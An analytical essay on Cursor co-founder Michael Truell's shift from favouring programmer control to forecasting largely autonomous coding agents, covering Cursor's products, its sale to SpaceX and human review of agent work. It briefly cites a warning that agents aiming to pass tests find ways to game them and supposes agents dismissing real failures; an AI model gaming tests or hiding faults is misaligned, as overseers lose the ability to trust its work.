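# Michael Truell on autonomous coding agents and human control of programming

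## Who Truell is and how Cursor moved from autocomplete to agents

Michael Truell is a co-founder of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. He has given two answers to the question of how much of a programming task an AI should do before a person looks at the work. In 2025 he argued for AI that leaves the programmer in control of the details. By February 2026 he was predicting that coding agents would soon do most development work, largely on their own. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests.

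Truell started Anysphere, Cursor's parent company, in early 2022 with three fellow MIT students and became its chief executive. Fortune's *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline* (2026) describes a keynote in which he called that period the "prehistoric times" of AI. According to Contrary Research, an investor-run site that profiles technology companies, the founders first worked on autocomplete for mechanical engineers' design software, found the market stagnant and the training data scarce, and switched to programming by the middle of 2022. GitHub Copilot already offered code suggestions as a plug-in for existing editors. The founders thought being a plug-in limited Copilot, so they built AI into a fork, their own version, of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free and very popular code editor. The fork was familiar to users, and Anysphere could change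 any part of it. By December 2025 Cursor had more than a million daily users.

### One button, built three ways

A programmer at a small online shop, for example, might want to add a "refund" button to the page where staff look up orders. The button itself takes a line or two of code, but the shop also needs a function that sends a refund request to the payment company, and a record of the refund. Programmers can easily forget to add a check that prevents a second refund if an employee clicks twice.

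She could build all this with Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, which predicts her next edit. When she opens the order page and begins to type the button, Tab suggests the rest. She presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab also predicts where she will edit next. According to Contrary Research, it uses her recent edits and errors flagged by the editor to suggest related changes elsewhere. After she adds "refunded" to one list of order statuses, for example, Tab may offer to add it to another. She writes code without having to state her goal, and she approves or ignores each proposed edit individually. The code will include the guard against double clicks only if she thinks of it or accepts a suggestion that contains it.

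Even within Tab, users can now approve more work with one keypress. In January 2025 Cursor released Fusion, an upgraded Tab model whose suggestions could be more than ten times as long as those of the March 2024 version.

Now suppose she uses a synchronous agent, which she directs through prompts while watching it work. Instead of code, she types "add a refund button to the order page, for staff only." In Cursor's agent mode, the agent looks for the relevant files, breaks the job into smaller steps, edits the code, checks the result and fixes errors that it detects. For a bigger job, it also shows a to-do list and ticks off items as it completes them. It finishes with a summary. She then sees a diff, which marks the lines the agent added, changed or removed, and she can accept or reject each edit. If the work has gone wrong, she can type a correction or go back to a checkpoint, a saved state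 of the code from before the agent's changes. The double-click guard is harder to check than it was with Tab, because if the agent left it out, she has to notice that it is missing from code she didn't write.

How much she approves along the way depends on her settings. Contrary Research reports that the user must explicitly approve every AI action that would change the code or run a command, but the same profile lists an auto-run setting. Both can be true if approval is the default and auto-run relaxes it. With approvals on, the agent waits for her permission before it runs the shop's tests, for example, while auto-run lets it continue without stopping, so that her main decision comes when she reads the diff.

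A cloud agent, which Cursor earlier called a background agent, works on its own remote computer while the programmer does something else. She types much the same sentence, perhaps with more detail because she does not plan to stay and answer questions, and turns to another job. The agent writes the refund function, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that goes through a check before anyone merges it into the shared code. She sees the finished proposal and decides whether to approve the merge. She can still read every line, and for code that moves money she probably should. If she merges it without reading the code at all, she is vibe coding. But the agent has already made its choices by the time she looks. If its code also puts every refunded item back in stock, including the broken ones, she may notice the mistake when she reviews the pull request,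 or she may not learn of it until a customer reports it.

Tab gives the programmer *step-by-step control*, since she sees each change as it happens and can correct it. A cloud agent leaves her with *review of results*, meaning that she sets the task and judges the finished work without following the steps between. A synchronous agent allows either one. She has something close to step-by-step control if she reads along and interrupts, but she is reviewing results if she switches on auto-run and checks the diff at the end.

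All of these arrangements can have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must steer, approve or check an agent's work. The phrase covers both a programmer who presses Tab forty times and one who clicks "merge" once, so it is not much use until someone specifies when the person steps in.

AI can also do some of the checking. Cursor's Bugbot reads pull requests, comments on bugs and security problems, and suggests fixes. Contrary Research reports that by mid-July 2025 Bugbot had flagged nearly 500,000 issues in its test period, a count that includes any mistaken flags. In December 2025 Cursor added an automated judge that picks the best output from several agents working on a task in parallel. If three agents each wrote the refund function, the programmer might read only the version the judge picked.

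### The order in which Cursor released these tools

Cursor mostly added new ways of working while keeping the old ones. At the end of 2025, a user could still build the refund button with Tab in the same editor that ran the agents. But the product could now do larger pieces of work for the programmer, and it showed her a different way of working first.

| Date | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
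| March 2023 | Cursor | An editor built on VS Code, with AI inside it |
| March 2024 | Original Tab model | AI predicts the programmer's next edit |
| January 2025 | Fusion | Tab's suggestions become much longer |
| Early 2025 | Agent mode becomes the default | A new request goes to an agent unless the user chooses otherwise |
| 2025 | Background agents | An agent can work while the programmer does something else |
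| October 2025 | Composer | Cursor has its own main coding model, alongside those it offers from other companies |
| February 24, 2026 | Cloud agents with their own computers | Each agent can use a whole remote machine |
| March 2026 | Event-triggered agents | An agent can start without a fresh prompt |
| April 2, 2026 | Cursor 3 | A major new version of the product |
| September 10, 2026 | Projects | A further feature for working with agents |

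Cursor made agent mode its default in early 2025, so it was already steering people towards agents in the year when Truell argued for control over details. The dates therefore rule out the explanation that he favored control while Cursor sold autocomplete and came to favor autonomy once it sold agents. Cursor's cloud agents with their own computers arrived in the same month as his prediction, which he framed as the start of a "third era" of software development.

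Since the March 2026 release, an event such as a new bug report can start an agent, under a rule that somebody set up in advance. In every earlier release, a person had to type the request. In the shop, an employee's complaint that there is no way to give a refund might start an agent, and the programmer could first learn of it when a pull request arrives. She would still decide whether to merge it, but the agent would have built the refund button without her asking for one.

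Cursor 3 followed within weeks. Rowe (2026), in *Cursor 3 Is Out and xAI Is Now Powering Its Next Model*, told developers that Cursor 3 was a different product, not just another feature release. Rowe also reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to rent Cursor the computing power to train its next coding model.

### A new owner

In April 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by then also housed his AI business, announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy it. SpaceX used the option in June, at a price of $60 billion in stock (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). Truell posted that he was "excited to be joining forces with SpaceX to build useful AI" (The National, 2026). *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report in The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk wanted to catch up with OpenAI and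 Anthropic in AI coding.

The acquisition took effect on August 14, 2026, and SpaceX confirmed it in a regulatory filing, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build on November 30, named after Musk's AI model Grok. The new name covers both Cursor's editor and SpaceX's existing coding tool for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that both now run on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Truell made both of his arguments before the name changed, so "Cursor" is still the natural name for the product he was describing.

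Co-founder is the only title that certainly still applies to Truell after the sale. He was chief executive in June, when he welcomed the deal. But when Cursor (2026) announced in August that the sale was complete, it signed the post "Cursor Team" and did not mention Truell or say who would run the business.

### What he was selling

Truell had a commercial interest in both of his arguments. He has not said so, but it is a fairly plain inference from his company's position.

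Cursor was a code editor, and programmers who want to see and correct each change need a good one. Its competitors in 2025 included Copilot, backed by Microsoft's sales force, and coding agents such as Cognition's Devin and Anthropic's Claude Code, which could take on large tasks without Cursor's editor. If the details of code still matter and people should control them, customers have a reason to pay for a better editor and to be wary of products that promise to make editors unnecessary.

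One person typing can use only so much autocomplete, but agents can run for hours, several at a time, so a company that supplies them can charge for far more computing. Cursor had its own coding model from October 2025, which gave it another reason to want heavy use. The incentive is stronger under SpaceX. In an August post, Cursor told customers that it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and that this would bring them more capable models at lower cost. The same post says the company has gone from "completing the next few lines of code" to "AI teammates". Truell's forecast that agents will do most development work would also mean a much bigger market than autocomplete, and he made it about two months before SpaceX took its option to buy Cursor.

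Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Cursor's 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern*, described Truell as a billionaire at 25. His financial interest in Cursor doesn't make either argument wrong, and because it gives him a reason to make both, it cannot explain on its own why he stressed control at one time and autonomy at another. It matters more for his factual claims. Truell is well informed about how programmers use Cursor and how much of their work its agents can do, but he also has a product to sell, so his numbers are worth comparing with those of people who had no stake in it.

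## Truell's case for keeping the programmer in control

Truell was already making this case before 2025. The earliest full version is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, an interview with all four founders from October 2024, where he hoped for a future in which "the programmer is in the driver's seat for a long time". He came back to it in three long interviews in 2025 and on stage at a Fortune conference that December. He never set it out as a list of premises, but the interviews add up to this argument:

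1. Software consists of many exact decisions.
2. A short request leaves most of those decisions open.
3. Someone with judgment, which he calls taste, has to make them.
4. So that person needs a precise way to state and edit what the software does.

### What a request for refunds leaves out

Truell told Fridman that much of the best engineering involves "tons of tiny micro decisions about what exactly you're building", along with hard trade-offs such as speed against cost. He thought people outside engineering tend to misunderstand the job, imagining that somebody writes a complete specification and the engineers then carry it out.

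The online shop illustrates how quickly these decisions pile up, though the example is not Truell's own. Suppose the owner wants customers to get their money back without contacting staff, so she types "let customers get refunds" to an agent. A customer who paid $40 for three $20 shirts in a three-for-two sale then returns one. The shop might owe the customer $20, the price on the label; $13.33, a third of the amount paid; or nothing, since two shirts would have cost $40 anyway. A shopkeeper could defend any of these amounts, and all of them fit the request.

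The owner probably wants a time limit too, but she hasn't given one. Even "30 days" would be ambiguous, because the period could start when the customer orders or when the parcel arrives, which could be two weeks apart.

Even a seemingly technical matter like double clicks requires someone to decide what counts as the same refund. If a customer clicks twice to refund a whole order, the payment company will probably refuse the second request because there is no money left to return. With a $20 refund on a $60 order, both requests could go through. The agent can block a second identical request, but that could also deny a refund to a customer who returns two identical shirts a minute apart.

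The finished program will do something in each of these cases. If the owner doesn't specify what and the agent doesn't ask, the agent decides as it writes the code, perhaps by following the shop's existing code or whatever is common in its training data. The owner accepts that choice when she merges the code, whether or not she knows there was one. In 2024, Truell worried that people who dealt with an AI only as they would with an engineering department would hand over many important decisions in this way without noticing.

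He didn't think a person should settle every detail, though. In the same interview, his co-founder Sualeh Asif described some edits as "zero entropy", a term from information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty. Once the programmer has made her intent clear, these edits contain no new information, and Tab should make them for her. If she renames the refund function, for example, every line that calls it has to change too, whereas nothing she has typed determines the answer to the three-for-two question.

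In August 2025 Truell went further, telling Newton in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, that programmers should have to specify only "the minimal intent necessary" and that the computer should fill in all of the gaps. This seems to conflict with keeping the programmer in the driver's seat, unless the computer fills only the gaps whose answers follow from what she has already said or that she wouldn't care about. Truell's argument depends heavily on a tool being able to tell those gaps from the others, but he did not explain how it should do so.

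### Taste, and whose decision it is

In *The rise of Cursor*, a May 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Truell listed taste among the skills he expected to matter more than technical coding ability. When the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked what he meant, he answered "having the right idea for what should be built", and conceded that the word might be a bit of a misnomer. He meant the logic of the software as well as the colors and smooth animations that people associate with the word. The three-for-two refund is therefore a question of taste in his sense, even though it has nothing to do with how the page looks.

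A month later, in Y Combinator's *Cursor CEO* (2025), an interview for the start-up investor's series How to Build the Future, he separated taste from what he called "human compilation". A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. He said programmers do something similar by hand, because they know what they want and could explain it to another person, but have to spell it out for the computer in loops and if-statements. He expected AI to take over more of that work, while taste would be "irreplaceable". He had meant the same thing in May when he said an engineer would come to feel like a "logic designer", spending more of her time on what the software should do and less on how it does it. He expected carefulness to matter less eventually too, though he said it was still an incredibly important skill.

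In premise 3, Truell tends to run together the claim that people judge these questions better than an AI does and the claim that the questions are theirs to judge. The first could stop being true, since an agent that had studied thousands of shops might well write a better refund policy than this owner would. The second depends on who is in charge, so better models don't weaken it. The owner is spending her own money, and she may want to be more generous than is strictly wise. Truell's wording sometimes points to this second claim, as when he said in 2024 that people would want to dictate such decisions as long as humans are the ones designing the software and companies aren't run entirely by AIs.

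### A world "after code"

On Lenny's Podcast, Truell rejected two popular views of the future of programming. In the first, programmers keep editing text in formal languages such as TypeScript and Rust, much as they do now. He thought AI would improve too much for that. In the second, people type requests to a bot, as if they were messaging their engineering department on Slack. He objected that a text box separate from the software lacks precision, and that someone who wants complete control needs to be able to point at what she wants to change.

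His own picture, which he called a world "after code", keeps a written version of the software's logic but makes it far shorter and easier to read. For the shop, part of it might look like this:

> Refund each returned item at its share of the price paid.
> Accept returns up to 30 days after delivery.
> Treat a repeated request for the same item as one request.

The owner could change a 30 to a 60, and the AI would change the underlying code to match. In June, Truell suggested that people might also point at things on the screen and adjust them directly, down to moving something a few pixels. By August he was imagining hundreds of thousands of lines instead of millions.

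He had not decided what the notation would look like. In May he said it would look more like English, perhaps as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch a program. In an undated interview that Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Michael Truell*, he said it would look less like English and more like a higher-level formal programming language. The shop owner can read the English phrase "its share of the price paid" without training, but she can't tell from it whether the price includes shipping. A formal language could rule out that ambiguity, but she would have to learn it.

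Either version can also be shorter than code only by leaving something out. Today's programming languages leave out a great deal too, but an ordinary compiler fills in the rest by fixed rules, so a programmer can learn what to expect. If an AI model fills in the rest, she has to trust the model or check the code. Truell called the approach a "fuzzy idea" in 2024 and "a bit risky" in August 2025, so premise 4 describes a need he had not yet found a way to meet.

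### Why he didn't build around full autonomy

Truell had separate reasons for avoiding chat boxes and autonomous agents. Chat is a poor way to express a decision, while a fully autonomous AI may also be making the decisions. Rachitsky asked him why Cursor had become an editor when other companies were building agents to do the whole job. Truell said he and his co-founders cared about giving people control over all of the decisions, partly for personal reasons. He also said the models of the time had "massive issues". People see an AI do something magical in one area, he said, and assume it must beat a smart person everywhere else.

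Only the second of these reasons stops applying as models improve. His investors had invested in his company on the basis of a similar view the year before. In *Investing in Cursor*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) said that the problem for most coding tasks was to make models perform well alongside a human developer, rather than in isolation.

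Truell's practical advice followed from the second reason. A programmer could write one long instruction, let the AI work, and review everything at the end. Or she could spend about the same total time specifying a little, reviewing a little, and repeating. Truell recommended the second approach and said that the most successful customers used it. He called giving the model one giant instruction a "recipe for disaster right now". For the shop, she would ask for full refunds first, read the result, and only then ask for partial ones. She would discover the three-for-two problem while there was still little code to change.

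Truell made an exception for tasks where it is easy to say both what you want and what a correct result looks like, such as many bug fixes. Arvid Lunnemark, another co-founder, had given an example in 2024. Copying and pasting sometimes failed in Cursor's chat box, and he would have loved to report that in two sentences, let an agent work on it, and review the fix a day later. The exception fits the argument well because "Copy and paste should work" leaves few decisions open, so premise 2 hardly applies and the programmer loses little by leaving the work to an agent.

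Truell's 2025 estimates of how much programming falls under this exception were fairly high. In June he imagined a stage at which professionals could rely on AI entirely for 25 to 30 percent of their development work without really looking at it. In August he said that, in the optimistic case, AI could within about a year turn high-level text instructions into finished changes for over half of programming as it then existed. He already expected a good deal of delegation in the months when he argued hardest for control, well before his forecast of February 2026.

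### "Shaky foundations"

Truell's warning about vibe coding is the part of his case that spread most widely. *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025, he compared the practice to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is under the floorboards or how the wiring runs. As the builder adds more floors, "things start to kind of crumble". The warning came before his forecast about agents, though it can look newer because Fortune ran the article again on March 27, 2026.

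In earlier interviews, Truell explained how the crumbling is supposed to happen. In May he said that people who don't understand the details soon create something so big that they can't change it. Suppose the shop's first refund code marks each order as either refunded or not. The code works, and nobody spends the few minutes it would take to read it. The sales report, tax records and stock count then come to rely on that mark. When the owner later asks for partial refunds, a yes-or-no mark can't record that a customer got back $20 out of $60, so the mark and every part that relies on it need to change.

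Truell limited the warning to software that has to last. In June he said that a start-up of two or three people often writes code that will last only weeks, and that the trouble comes when dozens or hundreds of people work on millions of lines over many years. He offered no measurements to support this. He also told the Fortune audience that Cursor's users could hand over an entire task where they wanted to, so he was warning against never looking at the code, not against using agents.

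Truell's view of how much code people should read also changed during the year. In June he said that AI wrote 40 or 50 percent of the lines produced in Cursor, and that professionals still read everything it produced. By August he thought that neither reading every line nor ignoring the code would really work. He proposed the higher-level notation as a middle way, but it was the least developed part of his plan.

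### Decades of change, and more work for engineers

Truell expected AI to bring enormous change over decades, which helps explain why he thought it was worth building tools that kept programmers in control. He told Newton that he was in the "messy middle" between people who saw little in AI and people who expected it to transform everything within two or three years. He compared AI to self-driving cars, which people in 2017 had expected to see everywhere within a year.

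Truell said that models could not learn continually from their work as an employee does, and he guessed that the field produced an idea big enough to solve such a problem about once every three years. He said they also could not take in all of a large company's software at once. In June he had estimated that 10 million lines of code came to perhaps 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Models also had trouble using programs by looking at the screen, and they had not shown that they could stay coherent on a task that would take a person weeks. These claims were about the models of mid-2025, and his "decades" depended on how long the obstacles lasted.

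Newton writes in the introduction that Truell says simple advances in tools like his won't cause job losses. Truell's claim in the interview itself is narrower. He agreed that work that once took eight hours now took five or six at some companies, but he doubted that programmers were working shorter hours, because demand for software is so elastic that people want a lot more of it when it gets cheaper to make. A team that does eight hours' work in five produces 60 percent more in the same time, so its employer has to want 60 percent more software for everyone to stay equally busy.

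Truell told Rachitsky in May that there would be more demand for engineers long into the future. As evidence, he cited an early job at a biotechnology company that needed far more internal tools than he could build. That is only one company, at a time when software was expensive. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on demand. Even in the end state, he said, people should have control over everything, and it would take professionals to exercise that control.

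### What if the agent asks, or guesses well?

A capable agent could find out what the owner wants instead of guessing. It could ask her about three-for-two sales before writing any code, or infer her wishes from the shop's terms and conditions and the way staff have handled past refunds. Aman Sanger, the fourth co-founder, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that even as a system gets close to perfect, a request often doesn't convey enough intent. The model could then ask for clarification, he said, or show five or six versions and let the user pick.

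Premise 1 is untouched by this. The shop still has to refund some particular amount for the returned shirt, whoever chooses it.

Premise 2 is weakened the most, because a short request plus everything the agent can look up may leave very little open. But if ten decisions are open and the agent has a 90 percent chance of guessing each one as the owner would, it gets all ten right only about 35 percent of the time, assuming the guesses are independent. At 99 percent each, it gets all ten right about 90 percent of the time. Asking the owner questions can prevent wrong guesses, but an owner who has to answer forty questions is still writing a specification, and the agent can only ask the right questions if it recognizes which of its guesses are doubtful.

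Lunnemark had a better reply than either of these. He told Fridman that you often don't know what you want until you have seen a first version, and that much of the value in programming comes from trying things and changing them. The owner may have no view on three-for-two refunds until she sees a customer get $13.33 and thinks it looks mean. No agent can ask her for, or infer, a preference she hasn't formed yet. This helps defend premise 2 for new products, where people are still finding out what they want, but it helps much less for routine work.

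An agent may come to have excellent taste, and premise 3 could then no longer rest on the claim that people judge better. The owner would still have the right to decide, but she could use it by telling the agent to do whatever most shops do. That right means she must be able to make any decision she cares about, but it doesn't establish Truell's stronger claim that a person with taste has to make those decisions.

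Truell gave his best answer to the objection in June 2025, on How to Build the Future. He said that even if you could talk to something as skilled as an entire engineering department, asking for changes through a text box would be imprecise, so people who care about control would need another way to make them. This seems right, and it saves premise 4 from the objection. But it only covers how the owner corrects the software, not when. She could go to lunch while an agent builds the entire refund system, then change 30 days to 60 on a page that lists every rule the system applies. She would have given up step-by-step control, and apart from Truell's doubts about the models of 2025, his argument gives her little reason to mind losing it.

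## Truell's case for giving agents more independence

Truell argued for giving agents more independence in *The third era of AI software development*, a short essay published on Cursor's blog on February 26, 2026. Less than three months earlier, he had warned a Fortune audience about vibe coding. In the essay, he described programmers who let agents write almost all of their code, and he expected agents like these to do most development work within a year.

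### Three eras

In Truell's first era, which lasted nearly two years, a person wrote code and Tab completed it. According to Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026), he thought of this as automating low-entropy, repetitive tasks, much like the predictable edits Asif talked about in 2024.

The second era was that of synchronous agents. Truell wrote that developers' habits changed slowly through the summer of 2025, then quickly when Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Cursor's Composer 1.5 arrived. He thought this era might last less than a year, according to gu-log's *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026), a commentary that quotes parts of his essay.

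Truell argued that a programmer can run only a few synchronous agents at once, because they need her attention while they work and compete for her computer's resources. Anthropic (2026), summarizing a conference talk by Alexi Robbins, Cursor's head of engineering for cloud agents, puts the limit at one or two tasks at a time. In the third era, each agent gets its own computer in the cloud, so agents no longer compete for resources on hers. Reducing the attention they need is harder, because leaving an agent alone for two hours doesn't help if it goes wrong after ten minutes. The third era therefore required better models as well as remote machines.

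A programmer can keep more agents busy if they work more independently. As an invented example, suppose each agent works for six minutes and then needs two minutes of her attention. She can keep at most four busy. If each agent instead works for two hours and then needs ten minutes of her attention, she can keep thirteen busy.

Truell's eras are loose labels, and his argument doesn't depend on how many there are. In Anthropic's undated interview *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, he counted four, with an "assistive editor era" between Tab and coding agents.

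### The factory

Truell wrote that Cursor was about "helping developers build the factory that creates their software" (quoted in gu-log), and no longer mainly about writing code.

In the online shop, the programmer would stop asking for one button at a time and spend more of her day setting up what agents need. She might set up a copy of the shop that uses pretend money, write down the refund rules where every agent can find them, and add a test that clicks the refund button twice. The next agent, perhaps one adding gift cards, would reuse all of this.

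The comparison is a bit misleading, because a car factory earns back its cost by making the same car many times. Nobody needs to build the same refund button twice, since copying software costs almost nothing. A software factory therefore pays off only to the extent that different jobs can share equipment. It is easy to believe that routine upgrades and bug fixes can, since they resemble each other, but this is less obvious for a feature the shop has never had.

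### What people still do, and how they check the work

Truell said that programmers who have adopted the new way of working spend their time breaking problems into parts, reviewing the agents' work and giving feedback. They run several agents at once and don't guide any of them from start to finish. Wallstreetcn sums up the person's role as defining the problem and setting the standards for review.

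The shop owner could still use those standards to settle the awkward cases from the previous year's argument. Before any agent starts, she could require that a double click produce only one refund, and set the refund due on a shirt from the three-for-two sale. But she would have to think of both cases in advance or notice them afterwards.

Truell wanted agents to return more than a diff so that programmers could review their work faster. A cloud agent can open the shop in a browser on its own machine, press the new button and record the screen. The programmer then gets logs, a video and a live preview that she can try. Truell argued that someone running several agents has usually forgotten the details of each task by the time it finishes. She can watch the video to recall the task and see whether the result works, instead of reconstructing the whole session from changed lines of code.

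This seems right for anything visible, but an agent's video shows only the cases the agent tried. A thirty-second video of a $20 refund going through is decent evidence that the button works, but it doesn't show whether refunds work for the three-for-two sale. The preview is more useful because the programmer can click the button twice or return one shirt, if she thinks to. Neither the video nor the preview would reveal that the refund code also writes customers' card numbers to a log file. Someone or something has to read the code to catch that, and Truell did include code among the things his programmers review.

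His argument depends a lot on how long review takes. If each of those two-hour tasks needs forty minutes of review instead of ten, the programmer can keep only four agents busy, which is no better than before.

Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, took up Truell's comparison but worried more about checking the code. He argued that the bottleneck is now verifying code rather than producing it. An agent that aims to pass tests will find ways to pass them, he wrote, and tests written after the code tend to confirm whatever the code does. He recommended writing the tests first, making sure they fail, and only then letting agents write the code. Until verification catches up, he considered human review "the safety system". That conclusion is Osmani's own, but it applies with some force to Truell's plan, whose savings come partly from spending less time on each review.

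### What his figures count

Truell's most widely repeated statistic is that autonomous cloud agents created 35 percent of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code. The figure counts pull requests that an agent created, so it doesn't support gu-log's description of them as work that AI did entirely, from defining the task onwards. A person may still have chosen the task, asked the agent for revisions and approved the merge.

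Each pull request also counts once, whatever its size, so the agents' share of pull requests doesn't measure their share of the work. If a company's programmers merge 65 substantial changes a week and agents start adding 35 spelling corrections, the agents' share becomes 35 percent, even though the programmers are doing as much as before. Cursor's agents were surely doing more substantial work than that, but the percentage doesn't show how much more. It could also understate the role of AI, because programmers may have used synchronous agents to write much of the other 65 percent.

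His other comparison counts Cursor's customers rather than their code. In March 2025 there were 2.5 Tab users for every agent user, and about a year later there were two agent users for every Tab user, a fivefold increase in the ratio of agent users to Tab users. Someone who uses both tools can belong to both groups. Truell also reported that agent usage had grown 15-fold. If that refers to how much work people gave to agents, the number of Tab users could have stayed level while the average agent user gave them three times as much. If it refers to the number of agent users, Tab users must have tripled. The published ratios fit both readings, but Wallstreetcn adds that, according to Truell, many users had stopped pressing the Tab key altogether.

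Cursor made agent mode the default in early 2025, which may explain some of the shift. The ratio is good evidence that Cursor's users moved from the first era to the second, but it doesn't separate cloud agents from synchronous ones, so it doesn't show whether they moved to the third. Truell's evidence for that move was the 35 percent figure, which came from a company whose staff build cloud agents.

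That share may have risen since. 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud* says that cloud agents now generate 56 percent of Cursor's merged pull requests, up from 10 percent in December, but the item is anonymous and undated, and 0dev is a weak source. Zakariasson (2026), a Cursor engineer, gave a more modest account in *Building your own software factory*, telling a conference in Europe that only parts of the company's product and organization operate fairly autonomously.

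### The forecast and the obstacles

In late February 2026, Truell forecast that agents of this kind would do "the vast majority of development work" a year later. As of early December 2026, that date is a little under three months away.

The forecast will be hard to score because Truell didn't say how to measure "development work", and the obvious measures give different results. If the term includes breaking problems down and reviewing results, the forecast might fail even if agents wrote every line of code, because those jobs take up the programmers' days. He must have meant mainly writing and testing code. The result also depends on whose code he meant. Agents could plausibly write 80 or 90 percent of Cursor's own pull requests by the deadline, but the same share across all the banks, hospitals and government offices that write software would be far more surprising.

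Truell acknowledged some obstacles. One was the flaky test, which sometimes fails even though nothing is wrong with the code. Suppose a test in the shop gives a false alarm one time in twenty. A programmer who runs it once a day sees a false alarm about once a month, recognizes it and runs the test again. If forty agents each run it once, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one gets a false alarm, and nobody is watching to tell the agent to carry on. A broken environment is worse. If the password for the pretend payment account expires, all forty agents stop. Truell wrote that at industrial scale, a fault like this, which one developer can work around, becomes "a failure that interrupts every agent run".

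Repairing the test is better than having an agent run it again, as a person would, because an agent that gets into the habit of dismissing failures will sooner or later dismiss a real one. The other obstacle Truell described was that agents need access to all the tools and context the job requires. An agent that can't see the shop's returns policy will have to guess at it. He called Cursor's newly released cloud agents only an early step towards solving these problems.

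Both obstacles concern the agent's working environment. Even with reliable tests and full access, an agent could still build something the owner doesn't want.

### Cursor 3 and the end of "micromanaging"

Five weeks later Truell put the essay's ideas into a product, Cursor 3. He and Asif introduced it on April 2 in *Meet the new Cursor* as a step towards fleets of agents that ship improvements autonomously. They complained that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents", keeping track of separate conversations and jumping between terminals, tools and windows.

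Much of what they meant by micromanaging is having too many windows open. Cursor 3 lists all of a programmer's agents in one sidebar, including those she started from her phone or Slack, and she gives up no control by having fewer windows open. She can also move an agent from the cloud to her own machine to edit and test its work, then send it back so it keeps running after she closes her laptop. That makes it easier for her to step in halfway through a long task.

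The original editor centered on code files, but Truell and Asif built the new interface from scratch around agents. They wrote that it would pull users "up to a higher level of abstraction", though users could still examine the details, open files or switch back to the original editor.

Some users thought this was the wrong priority. *Cursor 3* (adamfeldman, 2026), a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, opens with a complaint from a user called seamossfet, who missed "the old philosophy of letting the developer drive and the agent assist". Even when agents wrote the code, seamossfet still spent most of the time reading and reasoning about it, and found that snippets in a chat window made it harder to keep in mind. Another user argued that a programmer who drives can stop the AI from making mistakes and still knows the code afterwards.

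An engineer from Cursor replied that the company still believed in keeping developers in control. The engineer said users could view and edit files in the new interface, and that it was hard to ship real changes without doing so. The new interface was also a separate window, so anyone who preferred the Cursor 2 interface could keep using it, and the company was still improving that older version. One critic was partly persuaded and admitted to having judged too quickly, but still asked for more features centered on code.

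The engineer was right that Cursor had not taken anything away. But the complaint was mostly about direction, and on that point Truell and Asif's own announcement supports the critics. They promised to keep investing in the editor only "until codebases are self-driving". They gave no date and didn't define the phrase. Cursor has since described self-driving codebases as ones "where agents merge PRs, manage rollouts, and monitor production". That would remove the person from the merge, where the programmers in Truell's February essay were still judging the work.

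Some commenters in the thread were also happy with Cursor. A daily user who had tried Cursor 3 before its release said the new interface worked better now that agents did most of the work, and liked being able to return to the editor to make changes. This user gave cloud agents the simpler tasks. A product manager with little coding experience praised Cursor for letting people click on exactly what they wanted to change, so that the model didn't have to guess. Truell had asked for something close to this kind of pointing in 2025. Comments from a few dozen people who felt strongly enough to post can't show what most users thought, but they do show that Cursor satisfied some people's wish for control and frustrated others'.

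### Software on autopilot

In the Anthropic interview, Truell said building software was starting to feel like working with a human colleague. The trend that excited him most was agents that could run productively for hours or days "and really work with you". He was also excited about companies having software factories that improve their software "on autopilot".

People talk to a colleague during the work, whereas an autopilot appeals to them because they mostly don't have to. Truell's examples suggest that he wanted agents to act as colleagues on some jobs and as autopilots on others. He mentioned agents that work without a fresh prompt to fix reported bugs, upgrade the outside code a program relies on, and patch security holes. Most of these jobs have a fairly clear end point, like the bug fixes he had exempted from close supervision in 2025. He also said that Cursor wanted to give people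 more autonomy, so he evidently didn't think that making agents more independent had to leave their users with less of it. The interview was a friendly setting for Truell, since Anthropic sells some of its models to Cursor and published the conversation to promote them.

### Projects, or trust by degrees

The most detailed account of how a person might hand over control is *Introducing Projects*, published on September 10, 2026 by Truell's colleagues Robbins and Lindh. It presents the new feature as the "concrete implementation" of the vision from February. The user talks to a coordinator, an agent that writes no code but assigns tasks to other agents, potentially thousands of them. The agents save what they learn about the code and the user's preferences in shared files for later agents to use. The coordinator can also act without a prompt, on a schedule or when someone reports a bug.

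For a migration, the same kind of change made throughout a large body of code, Robbins and Lindh recommend delegating gradually. The user and the coordinator agree on a safe approach, and the user reviews each early pull request closely. They write, "As the fixes hold up, you review less." One Cursor engineer did this with the company's design system, its shared set of buttons, menus and other parts, at first reviewing every fix and correcting the bad ones. Now the coordinator scans every new pull request and adds an automatic check whenever a mistake appears twice. It is on track to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day, and the engineer checks in where attention is needed.

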